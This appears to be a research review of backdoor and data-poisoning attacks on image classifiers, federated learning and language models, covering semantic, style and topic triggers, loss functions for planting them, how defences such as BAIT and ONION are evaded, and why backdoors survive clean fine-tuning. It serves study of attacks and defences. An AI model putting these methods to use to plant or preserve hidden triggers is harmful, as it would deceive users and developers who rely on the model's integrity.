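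Activation clustering also flagged more than half of the clean face pictures. It relies on triggered inputs activating different neurons from clean ones, but Wenger and colleagues found correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the two sets of activations. They suggest this is because the model already has features for real objects but would have none for an artificial pattern. This is plausible, but they give correlations only for physical objects, so it isn't clear how much lower the figure would be for a yellow square. STRIP fails because sunglasses fade when it blends the picture with another, while a block of bright pixels stays visible.

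Spectral signatures found 65% of the doctored pictures from the public collections, but removing the flagged pictures and retraining lowered the ASR by only 4 points on average. In the face study it fell by less than two. The doctored pictures that remain help to explain this. If a quarter of the face pictures are doctored and the defence removes about 41% of those, at least 16% of the remaining pictures are still doctored, which is within the range that the attack needs.

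None of these defences trains the backdoored model further on clean data. The researchers in the face study considered fine-pruning, which does, but left it out because it requires a trusted clean data set that the trainer in their scenario doesn't have. Neither study therefore tested whether the backdoors survive fine-tuning. In the face models, poisoning changed only the last two layers, so a user who retrained those layers from scratch, as Gu and colleagues did for Swedish signs, would discard every parameter that had learned the backdoor.

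### Edited photographs in federated learning

Image-editing models have made doctored pictures easier to produce. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) automates the whole process. A language model proposes an object that suits the data set, an image generator adds it to each picture, and a third model checks the result. One example is a red flower added to a photograph of a dog. The paper also aims for robustness, but only in the sense that the backdoor survives blurring, printing and changes of light, not further training.

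In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used edited pictures to attack federated learning. One of their models classifies hair as black, blond, brown or grey. The trigger is a pair of sunglasses, which an editing model adds to faces, and the target label is "black". Another model recognises road signs, and its trigger is a small blue hat above a stop sign. Two of the eight participating clients are malicious.

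The malicious clients minimise a loss with three parts:

$$L_{CE}\;+\;\lambda_{sep}\big[\delta-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(T(x))\rVert^2\big]_+\;+\;\frac{\lambda_{reg}}{n}\lVert\theta-\theta_g\rVert^2$$

$L_{CE}$ is the loss on clean and triggered pictures, as in the ordinary poisoning objective. $\phi$ is the model's internal representation of a picture just before it predicts a label, and $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. The middle term pushes the representations of a face with and without sunglasses apart until their squared distance reaches $\delta$. The last term keeps the client's $n$ parameters $\theta$ close to the global ones, $\theta_g$, so that the server is less likely to reject the update as an outlier. The two $\lambda$s weight these extra terms.

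The table compares this attack with a plain one that lacks the two extra parts. In each cell, the plain attack's ASR comes first.

| How the server combines updates | Hair, ResNet-18 | Hair, VGG-16 | Signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg: weighted average | 77.2% → 81.3% | 91.6% → 91.7% | 96.6% → 100% |
| Trimmed Mean: drops extreme values of each parameter | 80.0% → 86.5% | 84.7% → 83.6% | 97.8% → 99.4% |
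| MultiKrum: keeps the updates closest to the others | 52.1% → 84.5% | 79.1% → 94.5% | 63.4% → 98.4% |
| FLAME: clusters updates and discards suspicious ones | 59.3% → 59.8% | 70.3% → 80.2% | 98.8% → 99.4% |
| FilterFL: tries to filter out what a backdoor adds | 62.1% → 87.8% | 57.6% → 78.1% | 89.8% → 90.0% |

Both attacks use semantic triggers, so the large gains under MultiKrum and FilterFL come from the extra parts of the loss, not from the realism of the sunglasses. Herath and colleagues write that natural triggers alone don't reliably get past the defences. They also claim that tests with artificial corner patches underestimate the danger, but they didn't test this directly by running their attack with such a patch.

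The lower hair-colour figures also need careful interpretation because, with four hair colours in equal numbers, the ASR could be 25% even without a backdoor. The researchers don't report the ASR on faces with sunglasses for a model trained by the honest clients alone, only its clean accuracy. The stronger attack is also easier to notice under MultiKrum, where the ResNet-18 model's clean accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% with honest clients only.

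These experiments don't show how long the backdoor would last without reinforcement, because the malicious clients take part in every round, including the last ten, over which the researchers measured the ASR. The introduction mentions a technique for storing the backdoor in parameters that matter little for clean data, which might help it last, but the algorithm as printed doesn't include that step.

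### Writing styles

Like the sunglasses, a writing style can serve as a trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step. The attack, BadStyle, uses one language model to rewrite ordinary requests in the chosen style and trains another to answer such requests normally but add a sentence promoting a website. An attacker could trigger this by sending a ticket in that style to a company whose support system uses the model.

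The researchers also tried hiding an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each request. With this instruction, GPT-4 produced the sentence for 90% of support tickets written in biblical style. But the method changes none of the model's parameters, so it works only while the prompt is in place, and fine-tuning can't remove it in the same way as a backdoor trained into the parameters.

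Planting the link by training was harder than with image labels. A promotional sentence is short compared with a full answer, so it contributes little to the loss, and the model may fail to learn it. Wei and colleagues therefore added two losses that concern only the target sentence:

$$L_{force}=-\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n}\log P(t_l\mid T(x),y,t_{<l}),\qquad L_{sup}=-\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n}\log\big(1-P(t_l\mid x,y,t_{<l})\big)$$

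Here $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words), $t_{<l}$ are the tokens before the $l$-th, and $y$ is the normal answer. The first loss trains the model to add the sentence to its answer when the request $x$ is in the trigger style, and the second trains it not to add the sentence otherwise.

With 20% of the training examples poisoned, the Shakespearean style's ASR on LLaMA-3.1 rose from 11% to 94% after this change. The biblical style reached between 93% and 96.5% on all four models tested (LLaMA-3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-14B). However, results varied between training runs. When the researchers repeated the training ten times for another experiment, the biblical style averaged 68% on LLaMA-3.1 instead of 96%, and the informal style 49% instead of 90.5%.

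Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models on customer support tickets, which were not in the training data. The biblical style triggered the backdoor on at least 97% of tickets, and the models added the sentence to at most 2.5% of ordinary ones. The legal style was much less selective. LLaMA-3.1 added the sentence to 73.5% of ordinary tickets, perhaps because many already sound formal. Wei and colleagues describe this as a test on an unknown downstream task, but the models received no further training, so it measures how well the backdoor carries over to new inputs.

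Defences that inspect the input did poorly. One measures perplexity, which is higher when a language model rates a text as less likely. Requests in the step-by-step style averaged a perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for the original requests. Another defence, ONION, looks for words that don't fit their context. It flagged around 80% of requests containing a meaningless trigger word, but at most 11% of requests in any of the six styles.

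BAIT, by contrast, ignores the trigger and searches for a target text that the model is unusually likely to produce. It recovered the attacker's sentence from 220 of 240 models with style triggers and from 109 of 120 with other triggers, so using a natural style as the trigger gave no protection. The researchers then trained the models to begin every answer with a harmless stock sentence, which diverted BAIT's search and reduced its success on the style-triggered models to 64 of 240. The same method also worked when the triggers were fixed words and sentences, though somewhat less well.

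### Topics as triggers

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) compares syntactic triggers, which are particular tokens, with semantic triggers, which are based on the input's meaning. The attacker wants the model to give a slanted answer when the trigger appears. A semantic trigger might be any question about a certain politician, which ordinary users will ask without the attacker having to insert anything into the input. In this scenario, the attacker builds the model and can poison as much of the training data as they like.

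In more than 1,000 evaluations, both semantic and syntactic triggers produced the intended bias and largely preserved the model's general ability. Semantic triggers were generally better at making answers negative, and neither kind was very effective at making them positive. Some of the difference may come from the method of attack rather than the trigger, because the syntactic attacks rely on separate techniques, such as adjusting the model's internal representation of certain words.

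Das and colleagues expected semantic backdoors to be harder to remove because they thought these backdoors were spread more widely through the model. They tested two defences. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal state changes more evenly from layer to layer, since triggered inputs tend to cause irregular jumps. CleanGen compares the suspect model with a trusted one during text generation and replaces words to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability. Both could mitigate the backdoors, but with either a substantial loss of general ability or a lot of extra computing. CROW involves further training, but its objective targets backdoors, so we can't infer from its success how ordinary fine-tuning would affect a topic trigger.

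### Why clean training need not preserve the link

Looking ordinary helps a trigger get past a person or filter that inspects the input, but it does not affect the loss in clean fine-tuning. The trigger's effect on that loss depends on whether the object appears in the clean data and which labels it appears with.

Fine-tuning on clean data directly penalises the link between an everyday object and the target label only if the object appears in that data. Suppose a backdoored model gives a woman in sunglasses a 99% probability of being the target person and a 1% probability of being herself. A correctly labelled picture of her in sunglasses then has a cross-entropy loss of about 4.61, while a picture the model gets right with 90% confidence has a loss of about 0.11. The first picture adds about as much to the total loss as 44 of the second kind, so weakening the link is an effective way to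 reduce the loss. Clean data doesn't normally contain artificial triggers such as yellow squares, so fine-tuning may remove an ordinary-object trigger more easily than one of these.

The face study's experiment on accidental triggering fits this argument. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories and found that more than half of these accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. But only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever set off the sunglasses backdoor. The researchers traced this to three volunteers who wore eyeglasses in their clean, correctly labelled pictures. When the team removed those three people and retrained the models, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

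Training on a few correctly labelled pictures of glasses had evidently made the model ignore nearly every pair except the attacker's. This doesn't test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, because the clean pictures were in the training set from the start, alongside doctored ones that kept the link to the attacker's pair strong. Clean fine-tuning would not include the doctored pictures.

The risk to the attacker is greatest when the trigger is a common object. Jeans made a good trigger in the public collections because they appear with so many other things. For the same reason, anyone who fine-tunes the model on similar photographs is likely to include correctly labelled pictures with jeans in them, which could weaken the backdoor. Clean pictures of deer, by contrast, would continue to support the link between antlers and "deer".

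## What clean training does to artificial triggers

Clean data neither supports nor contradicts the link between an artificial trigger and the target label, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether further training on such data removes the link. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, prove that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, argue that fine-tuning barely changes the parameters that carry it. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the model.

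### A proof that the backdoor disappears

Each training step adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The learning rate scales the adjustment. A parameter with zero gradient stays the same.

Li and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex. If we picture the loss as a landscape over all possible parameter values, a strongly convex loss is a single bowl that curves upwards in every direction and has one lowest point. Formally, a loss $f$ is strongly convex with constant $\sigma > 0$ if, for any two sets of parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

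$$(\nabla f(\theta)-\nabla f(\theta'))^{\top}(\theta-\theta')\;\ge\;\sigma\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2$$

where $\nabla f$ is the list of gradients. They assume this for the clean loss, with constant $\sigma_b$, and for $L_p$, the loss on triggered pictures, with constant $\sigma_p$. An attacker who minimises the weighted sum of the two losses arrives at parameters $\theta_{mix}$, and an honest trainer arrives at $\theta_0$. The distance between them has a limit:

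$$\lVert\theta_{mix}-\theta_0\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\alpha\,\lVert\nabla L_p(\theta_0)\rVert}{\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b}$$

The gradient in the numerator measures how strongly training on the triggered pictures would change a clean model's parameters, and $\alpha$ is again the weight of those pictures in the poisoning objective.

Fine-tuning removes the attacker's term and starts from $\theta_{mix}$. Because the bowl has only one lowest point, training heads for $\theta_0$ wherever it starts. The theorem states that with a learning rate of $1/(\sigma_b t)$ at step $t$, the model comes within a distance $\epsilon$ of $\theta_0$ after

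$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,(\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b)}$$

steps, where the constant $\gamma_p$ limits how steep the loss on triggered pictures can be. If both $\sigma$s are 1, doubling $\alpha$ doubles the number of steps, and so does halving $\epsilon$. The clean data must come from the same distribution as the original training data. The proof also assumes that the poisoned model starts at least a certain distance from the clean one, but this affects only the number of steps.

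The theorem concerns the distance between two sets of parameters and doesn't include the ASR. If the fine-tuned model nearly matches a clean one, it should respond to the trigger as the clean one does. For an artificial trigger on ten-class data, that would usually mean an ASR of about 10%. If the trigger already works on clean models, being close to one offers no protection.

### Neurons that clean pictures never activate

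Real neural networks are not single bowls. The networks that Liu and colleagues studied consist largely of neurons that compute

$$a=\max(0,\;w\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the output of the previous layer and $w$ and $b$ are the neuron's own parameters. When $w\cdot h+b$ is negative, the neuron outputs zero and is silent. The gradient for its weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,w\cdot h+b>0\,]\cdot h$$

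where the factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. Suppose a neuron responds to the yellow square and stays silent on every clean picture. Its gradient is then zero throughout clean fine-tuning. The weights that carry its output to the next layer also have a gradient of zero, because that output is zero. The neuron can still respond to the square afterwards.

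This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the clean loss is strongly convex and so curves upwards in every direction. If changing $w$ has no effect on the model's output for any clean picture, the clean loss is flat in that direction. The theorem's assumption therefore rules out silent neurons.

Weight decay, a common training technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, does shrink the parameters of silent neurons, but slowly. With Li and colleagues' experimental settings, it would shrink an otherwise untouched parameter by about 0.005% per step, or 5% in a thousand steps. Fine-tuning can also weaken the backdoor indirectly by changing the layers before and after the silent neurons.

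Liu and colleagues found neurons of this kind in backdoored models for recognising faces, spoken digits and road signs. When they removed the least active neurons from one layer of the face model, its ASR dropped from 99% to zero and its clean accuracy fell by around four points. They then tried fine-tuning alone. They also built a second version of each attack in which triggered and clean inputs activate the same neurons. If a backdoor survives fine-tuning because its neurons are inactive on clean inputs, fine-tuning should remove this version more easily.

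| Task and trigger | Ordinary backdoor, before → after | Backdoor in shared neurons, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, pasted sunglasses | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Spoken digits, noise pattern | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Road signs, Post-it (any wrong label counts) | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

The road sign results fit the argument well, but the spoken digit results don't, since fine-tuning weakened the ordinary backdoor more than the one in shared neurons. The face results are even harder to explain, because the ordinary backdoor clearly used silent neurons, yet fine-tuning removed it completely. Silent neurons probably do help backdoors persist, but they can't be the only factor.

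The sunglasses may also have been easier to unlearn because the face data came from YouTube videos, where some people may have worn glasses. Liu and colleagues don't report whether any did, and the three networks differ in other ways too.

### Lower clean loss with the backdoor intact

A backdoor can also survive in neurons that clean pictures do activate. A well-trained backdoored model already has a low clean loss, so its gradients are small and fine-tuning may change its weights very little. Liu and colleagues noted that an attacker could exploit this by supplying a model whose weights are near a minimum of the clean loss where the backdoor is still present.

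Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, found that ordinary backdoored models often have such a minimum. They fine-tuned models with four kinds of backdoor on clean pictures and examined the straight line from the initial parameters $\theta_{init}$ to the fine-tuned ones $\theta_{ft}$:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{init}+t\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init}),\qquad 0\le t\le 2$$

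Between $t=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $t=1$, the clean loss fell. The backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered pictures with the target label, stayed low for every attack except BadNets, so the other backdoors still worked. When the researchers continued past $t=1$ towards $t=2$, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the clean loss hardly changed, which means that fine-tuning had moved the parameters in a useful direction but not far enough.

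They explain this with an approximation. If $\theta_{init}$ is a local minimum of the backdoor loss $L_{bd}$, then near it

$$L_{bd}(\theta_t)-L_{bd}(\theta_{init})\;\approx\;\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})^{\top}H\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the backdoor loss curves around $\theta_{init}$. Going twice as far raises the backdoor loss about four times as much. If the loss is flat in that direction, however, the right-hand side is close to zero and moving further achieves little.

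Wei and colleagues also tested plain fine-tuning on seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 models, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

| Artificial trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed patch (BadNets) | 95.0% | 1.5% |
| Pattern that varies with the picture (Input-aware) | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 98.3% | 2.4% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 89.7% | 17.1% |
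| Faint pattern, different for each picture (SSBA) | 97.9% | 74.8% |
| Smooth, low-frequency pattern (LF) | 99.3% | 78.4% |
| Pattern blended over the picture (Blended) | 99.9% | 96.1% |

The average ASR after fine-tuning was 39%, which describes none of these triggers well. Clean accuracy does not indicate whether a backdoor has been removed. It fell by less than one point for the three backdoors that mostly survived and by 1.4 points for the small patch, which fine-tuning removed. It rose for the other three.

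The ranking of triggers varies between experiments. The input-aware backdoor survived in the experiment along the line but disappeared in this one, which used a different amount of clean data. The attacker's training also matters. When Wei and colleagues trained models to settle in a broad, flat region of the loss, the small patch still had an ASR of 26% to 71% after fine-tuning, with the highest figure in the flattest region. The same training didn't make the blended pattern more durable.

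### How far the parameters must move

Li and colleagues followed their proof with experiments on real networks, where its assumptions don't hold. They poisoned 10% of the data once, then updated each model repeatedly with clean pictures, rotated or recoloured a little more each time. The attack success rates of all three triggers (a patch, a blended pattern and warping) declined over the updates, while clean accuracy held steady. Backdoors planted during the initial training usually lasted longer than ones planted in a later update.

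More visible triggers also lasted longer. The researchers suggest that real objects might therefore make triggers that last and look innocent, but they didn't test any.

The theorem predicts that heavier poisoning takes longer to undo. In the real networks this was true only up to a point, after which a larger share of poisoned data made the backdoor fade faster. Increasing each update from 5 to 20 epochs helped little. The researchers suggest that the parameters may have been stuck in a local minimum.

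The learning rate had a much bigger effect. At 0.5, fifty times the default, no backdoor kept an ASR above 50% after even one update, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 60% after 15 updates. A schedule that raised the learning rate to as much as 0.5 and then lowered it worked nearly as well against the backdoors and kept accuracy at 91%. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found along the line. Many small steps can leave a model in the region where the backdoor works, while a few large ones may move it out.

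Backdoors also faded faster when the pictures were changed more. Unfamiliar pictures raise the clean loss, which produces larger gradients and moves the parameters further. So the number of steps, which the theorem uses, can't by itself determine whether a model has had enough fine-tuning.

### Why personal models resist

Personalisation is also a form of clean training, except that honest clients keep receiving global parameters that may be poisoned. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, ran 600 experiments to test whether it protects those clients. The experiments covered four attacks on six personalisation methods, using CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters with a different writer for each client. One malicious client took part in every tenth round and could alter its own data but not how it trained.

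Sharing the full model gave no protection, and personal models were more vulnerable the more their training depended on the global model. Sharing only part of the model helped a great deal. FedRep, which keeps each client's classifier private, brought the ASR below 10%. Qin and colleagues conclude that the private layers stop the backdoor from spreading between personal models.

*You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* supports this for private classifiers but not for FedBN, which keeps only the batch-normalisation layers private. FedBN gave negligible protection in the paper's experiments, whereas Qin and colleagues found that it significantly improved robustness. The paper attributes the resistance of private classifiers to differences between clients. Poisoning shifts the class boundaries in the attacker's classifier, but honest clients train their classifiers on different, unpoisoned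 data, so their boundaries differ. The attacker's classifier can therefore label a triggered picture "speed limit" while the honest clients' classifiers label it "stop".

An attacker who controls its own training can get around this. The paper's attack poisons only the shared encoder, so that it represents triggered pictures much like pictures of the target class, and trains the attacker's classifier on clean data. It reached an ASR of 94% on handwritten digits and 59% on CIFAR-10 against FedPer, a close relative of FedRep. Qin and colleagues' finding therefore holds for the weaker attacker they studied, not for private classifiers in general. *BDpFL* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes personalised federated learning as not robust against backdoors.

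### Three causes of failure

Fan and colleagues investigated why existing attacks fail in personal models. They trained ResNet10, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 rounds, with the data split unevenly among 100 clients, ten of them compromised. Six existing attacks, all with artificial triggers, had attack success rates of 64% to 97% under FedAvg, which has no personalisation, and 13% to 28% under FedRep.

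The diagnosis used two of these attacks, Neurotoxin and PGD-Backdoor. Neurotoxin plants the backdoor in the 10% of parameters that training changes least, so it deliberately exploits the weakness seen in silent neurons. PGD-Backdoor limits how far the poisoned parameters move from the global ones.

With full sharing, the backdoor reaches a personal model only through the penalty that pulls that model towards the global one. Fan and colleagues removed this penalty, then restored it with extra weight on the parameters that respond most to triggered pictures. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) averaged over FedProx, Ditto and pFedMe.

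| Pull towards the global model | Neurotoxin, global → personal | PGD-Backdoor, global → personal |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 93% → 73% | 93% → 76% |
| None | 93% → 12% | 92% → 11% |
| Weighted towards the backdoor | 93% → 91% | 92% → 90% |

Without the pull, the personal models are close to the 10% floor because they train only on clients' clean data and never learn the backdoor, so the low rate isn't evidence of forgetting. The usual pull transfers most of the backdoor, and the weighted pull transfers nearly all of it. An attacker can't apply the weighted pull, because that would require changing how honest clients train.

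With partial sharing, the private layers make the attack less successful. Neurotoxin's ASR was 59% under FedBN and 28% under FedRep. Fan and colleagues then froze the shared layers and trained only the private ones for 15 steps on a mixture of triggered and clean images. The ASR rose to 97% under FedBN and 99% under FedRep. They conclude that the backdoor was already in the shared layers, but the private layers hadn't learned to respond to it.

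Another possible explanation is that those 15 steps planted a new backdoor in the private layers. To rule this out, the researchers ran a control with unattacked models, and the ASR stayed between 10% and 11%. But the paper describes this control in two ways. According to the main text, they trained the private layers as before, which would include triggered pictures. In that case, the control shows that private layers can't learn the backdoor by themselves in 15 steps. According to the appendix, however, they used only clean pictures. The control would then show only that clean models trained on clean pictures have no backdoor, and the other explanation would remain possible.

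Other results still make the researchers' conclusion plausible. The attack on FedPer showed that a poisoned encoder can mislead classifiers that have seen only clean data. Fan and colleagues also tested FedPAC, which combines classifiers from several clients, and Neurotoxin's ASR there was 82%. But most of the other attacks gained much less from the change, and one that splits its trigger among the compromised clients reached only 18%.

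The remaining cause is that clean updates dilute the backdoor. When only one of the 100 clients is compromised, the server picks it about once in ten rounds, and honest clients train the model in between. Going from ten compromised clients to one lowered Neurotoxin's ASR under FedBN from 92% to 68% when data were evenly divided, and by nearly 50 points when they were not. Fan and colleagues argue that when clients' data are alike, a poisoned model already fits everyone's clean pictures, so honest training hardly changes it. Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied how much the pictures changed between updates.

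FedRep also lost most of its advantage when data was distributed evenly across clients. With ten compromised clients, Neurotoxin's attack success rate was 95% instead of 28%, which is consistent with the protection coming from differences between the clients' classifiers.

Clients can dilute a backdoor further by fine-tuning their personal models after federated training ends. Under FedBN, Neurotoxin's ASR fell from 59% to 40% after 15 clean steps, 32% after 30 and 18% after 45 (about three passes over a client's data). Under FedRep, it fell from 28% to 16%. These backdoors faded much faster than the blended pattern that Wei and colleagues tested, but they were weaker to begin with. The learning rate may also have contributed. Clients in these experiments train at 0.1, ten times Li and colleagues' default, although Fan and colleagues don't give a separate rate for the final fine-tuning. Fan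 and colleagues' own attack builds its trigger from features of the target class, so it doesn't rely on a link that clean data lacks.

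## Why features of the target class persist

Suppose the target label is "deer". Clean data contains pictures of deer, and a model that labels them correctly has learned to link features of deer, such as antlers, to the label. Clean fine-tuning shows the model more deer, which reinforces the link instead of erasing it. A small change to a picture of something else, such as a truck, can make the model detect the same features. If all of this is true, the model will still label the altered picture "deer" after fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues designed their attack, Bad-PFL, around this argument.

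### A worked example

A toy model with invented numbers shows how clean training treats a patch, a feature of the target class and an everyday object. The model only decides whether a picture belongs to the target class. It computes

$$s = w\cdot x - 2,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where each entry of $x$ is 1 if the picture contains a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ holds one weight per feature, $s$ is the score, and $p$ is the probability of the target label. A picture with none of the features scores −2, which gives 12%. Assume that a poisoned model starts with a weight of 4 for each feature. Adding any one of them to a picture then raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%.

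The patch never appears in the clean data. Half of the clean pictures contain the target-class feature, and all of these have the target label. Another 5% contain the object, and none of these have it. Fine-tuning keeps the −2 fixed and changes the weight of each feature $j$ at every step by the rule

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j-0.1\,\big[f_j\,(p_j-y_j)+0.05\,w_j\big]$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of clean pictures that contain the feature, and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives the target label when the feature is present. The value of $y_j$ is 1 if those pictures have the target label and 0 if they don't. The step size is 0.1, and the last term is weight decay with a strength of 0.05. The table gives the results after 500 steps, and its last column gives them without weight decay.

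| Feature | Final weight | Probability of the target label | Probability without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, absent from clean data | 0.33 | 16% | 88% |
| Target-class feature, in 50% of the data | 2.90 | 71% | 97% |
| Object with other labels, in 5% of the data | 0.12 | 13% | 55% |

For the patch, $f_j$ is zero, so only weight decay changes its weight. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.995, which reduces it from 4 to about 0.33 after 500 steps. The weight of the target-class feature settles near 2.9, where the gradient and weight decay terms cancel (0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.05w). For the object, both terms push the weight down.

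The patch fades only because the weight decay is so strong. The rate is 0.5% per step, a hundred times the rate in Li and colleagues' experiments. At their rate, the patch would still produce a probability of 87% after 500 steps. Without decay, the patch stays at full strength and outlasts the object.

The target-class feature ends up highest in both columns, but this assumes that the target class makes up half of the data, which is a large share. With ten equally common classes, it makes up only a tenth. The feature's weight then drops to about 1.4 with the same weight decay, and the probability drops to 35%. The link between a feature and the target class can therefore weaken even when clean data supports it, if the other forces on the weight are stronger.

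### Clients without the target class

A client that has no pictures of deer has no antlers in its data either. In the toy model, its weight for antlers would shrink exactly as its weight for the patch does. A real classifier could lose the link between antlers and "deer" faster, because cross-entropy training lowers the score of "deer" a little on every picture of something else, and nothing in this client's data raises it again.

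Such clients are rare in Fan and colleagues' usual setting. They report the number of training pictures per class for ten of their clients. Of the 100 combinations of client and class, one has no pictures and another 16 have one to four. In the most uneven split they tried, 29 have none. The attack success rate (ASR) rose as the clients' data became more alike, which fits the argument, although a more even split changes other things too.

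They answer that a client with no pictures of the target class still receives the link from the global model, which other clients have trained, and that the attacker's clients strengthen the link. The only countermeasure they can think of is for clients to leave the target class out of their fine-tuning, which they point out would badly hurt accuracy on that class. But a client with no pictures of the class leaves it out automatically, and the lost accuracy won't show up when the client tests the model on its own data.

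The answer is also less convincing for FedRep, where each client's private classifier has to learn to map features to labels from that client's own pictures.

Fan and colleagues show how the ASR varies between clients, but don't report it separately for clients that lack the target class. Under FedRep, only two clients had an ASR below 90%. Under FedBN, the average was 82%, with a quarter of clients below 84% and half below 90%, so the lowest quarter must average between 43% and 59%. The researchers suspect that private batch-normalisation layers lead these clients' models to learn somewhat different features. Missing target-class pictures seem a less likely cause, since they should lower the ASR more under FedRep.

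Zeng, Lou and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *BAPFL*. They study federated learning in which clients exchange prototypes (the average internal representation of each class) instead of model parameters. On handwritten digits, a standard backdoor attack had an ASR of only 10% to 20% in this setting, compared with over 80% when clients shared the whole model. One reason they give is that some clients have no examples of the target label and so never learn to predict it. When they gave every client some target-class pictures, the ASR rose. Their trigger wasn't made from target-class features, so the experiment shows only that a client's model must learn the target label before any trigger can produce it.

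### Which features the model needs

An accurate model has to learn some features of deer, but not all of them. If it can recognise deer by their legs and coat, it can lose the link between antlers and "deer" and remain accurate. Fan and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is unlikely to erase the link because accuracy would fall. Their argument holds for the target class's features taken together, but not necessarily for each one.

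An attacker who fits the trigger to the model largely avoids this problem, because the search finds features the model already relies on. But the trigger must also work on personal models that the attacker can't see. Most of Tao and colleagues' triggers carried over to models of other designs, which is encouraging for the attacker.

Fine-tuning may not strengthen the link between deer features and the deer label. A model that already labels its deer correctly has small gradients on those images, so fine-tuning may leave the link as it was, which is enough for the attacker.

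### Bad-PFL in personal models

Tao and colleagues' survey already showed that faint changes to a whole picture can make a model predict another class. Bad-PFL uses changes of this sort. Its trigger adds two layers of noise to a picture:

$$T(x)=x+\delta+\xi$$

The first, $\delta$, makes the global model more likely to predict the target label. A small neural network, the generator, computes a different $\delta$ for each picture. The second, $\xi$, makes the model less confident in the correct label:

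$$\xi=\sigma\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x;\theta_g),\,y)\big)$$

where $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. Each layer can change a pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels, and people can hardly see the difference. The compromised clients refit the generator to the current model whenever the server picks them, then train the model on pictures with the new triggers.

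The table compares the attack success rates with the best result from the six artificial-trigger attacks, in the same CIFAR-10 setting as before.

| Method | What clients share | Bad-PFL | Best artificial trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Everything, with no personal model | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| SCAFFOLD | Everything, with a correction for differences between clients | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| FedProx | Everything, with a pull towards the global model | 99.7% | 88.9% |
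| Ditto | Everything, with a separate personal model | 94.1% | 79.2% |
| FedPAC | Encoder, plus a mix of several clients' classifiers | 99.1% | 82.1% |
| FedBN | Everything except batch normalisation | 82.2% | 59.5% |
| FedRep | Encoder only | 98.0% | 28.4% |

The advantage is largest under FedRep, as expected, because a private classifier learns the target class from clean pictures. In another test, clients replaced their FedRep classifiers with new ones trained on their own data. Bad-PFL's ASR was still 89%, compared with 20% for Neurotoxin, so the new classifiers must have learned the link between the trigger and the target class from clean pictures and the shared encoder.

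The FedBN result is harder to interpret. Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026), in *DCInject*, reran Bad-PFL under FedBN with the same number of clients and type of network, but for 400 training rounds instead of 1,000. On CIFAR-10, Bad-PFL had an ASR of 91.6%, while a plain BadNets-style patch had 94.9%. Bad-PFL was ahead by one to six points on three other data sets, but the patch scored at least 92% on all four.

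This contradicts the claim that artificial triggers are hard to get into personal models, at least for FedBN. It agrees with *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning*, which found that keeping batch normalisation private gave hardly any protection. The choice of patch may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues found that more visible triggers last longer. Birhan and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison under FedRep or after ordinary fine-tuning, where Bad-PFL's advantage is clearer.

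### After 45 clean steps

In Fan and colleagues' test, 45 fine-tuning steps on clean data cut Neurotoxin's attack success rate under FedBN from 59.5% to 18.4%, but cut Bad-PFL's only from 82.2% to 80.1%. Under FedRep, Bad-PFL's rate fell from 98.0% to 97.0%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, so the clients got some benefit from the extra training.

The sharp contrast with Neurotoxin is the best direct evidence that this kind of trigger lasts longer. But 45 steps is a short test, about three passes over a client's data, whereas Li and colleagues gave their models many updates of at least five passes each. Even the patch in the toy model, which strong weight decay eventually removes, would still produce a probability of 77% after 45 steps.

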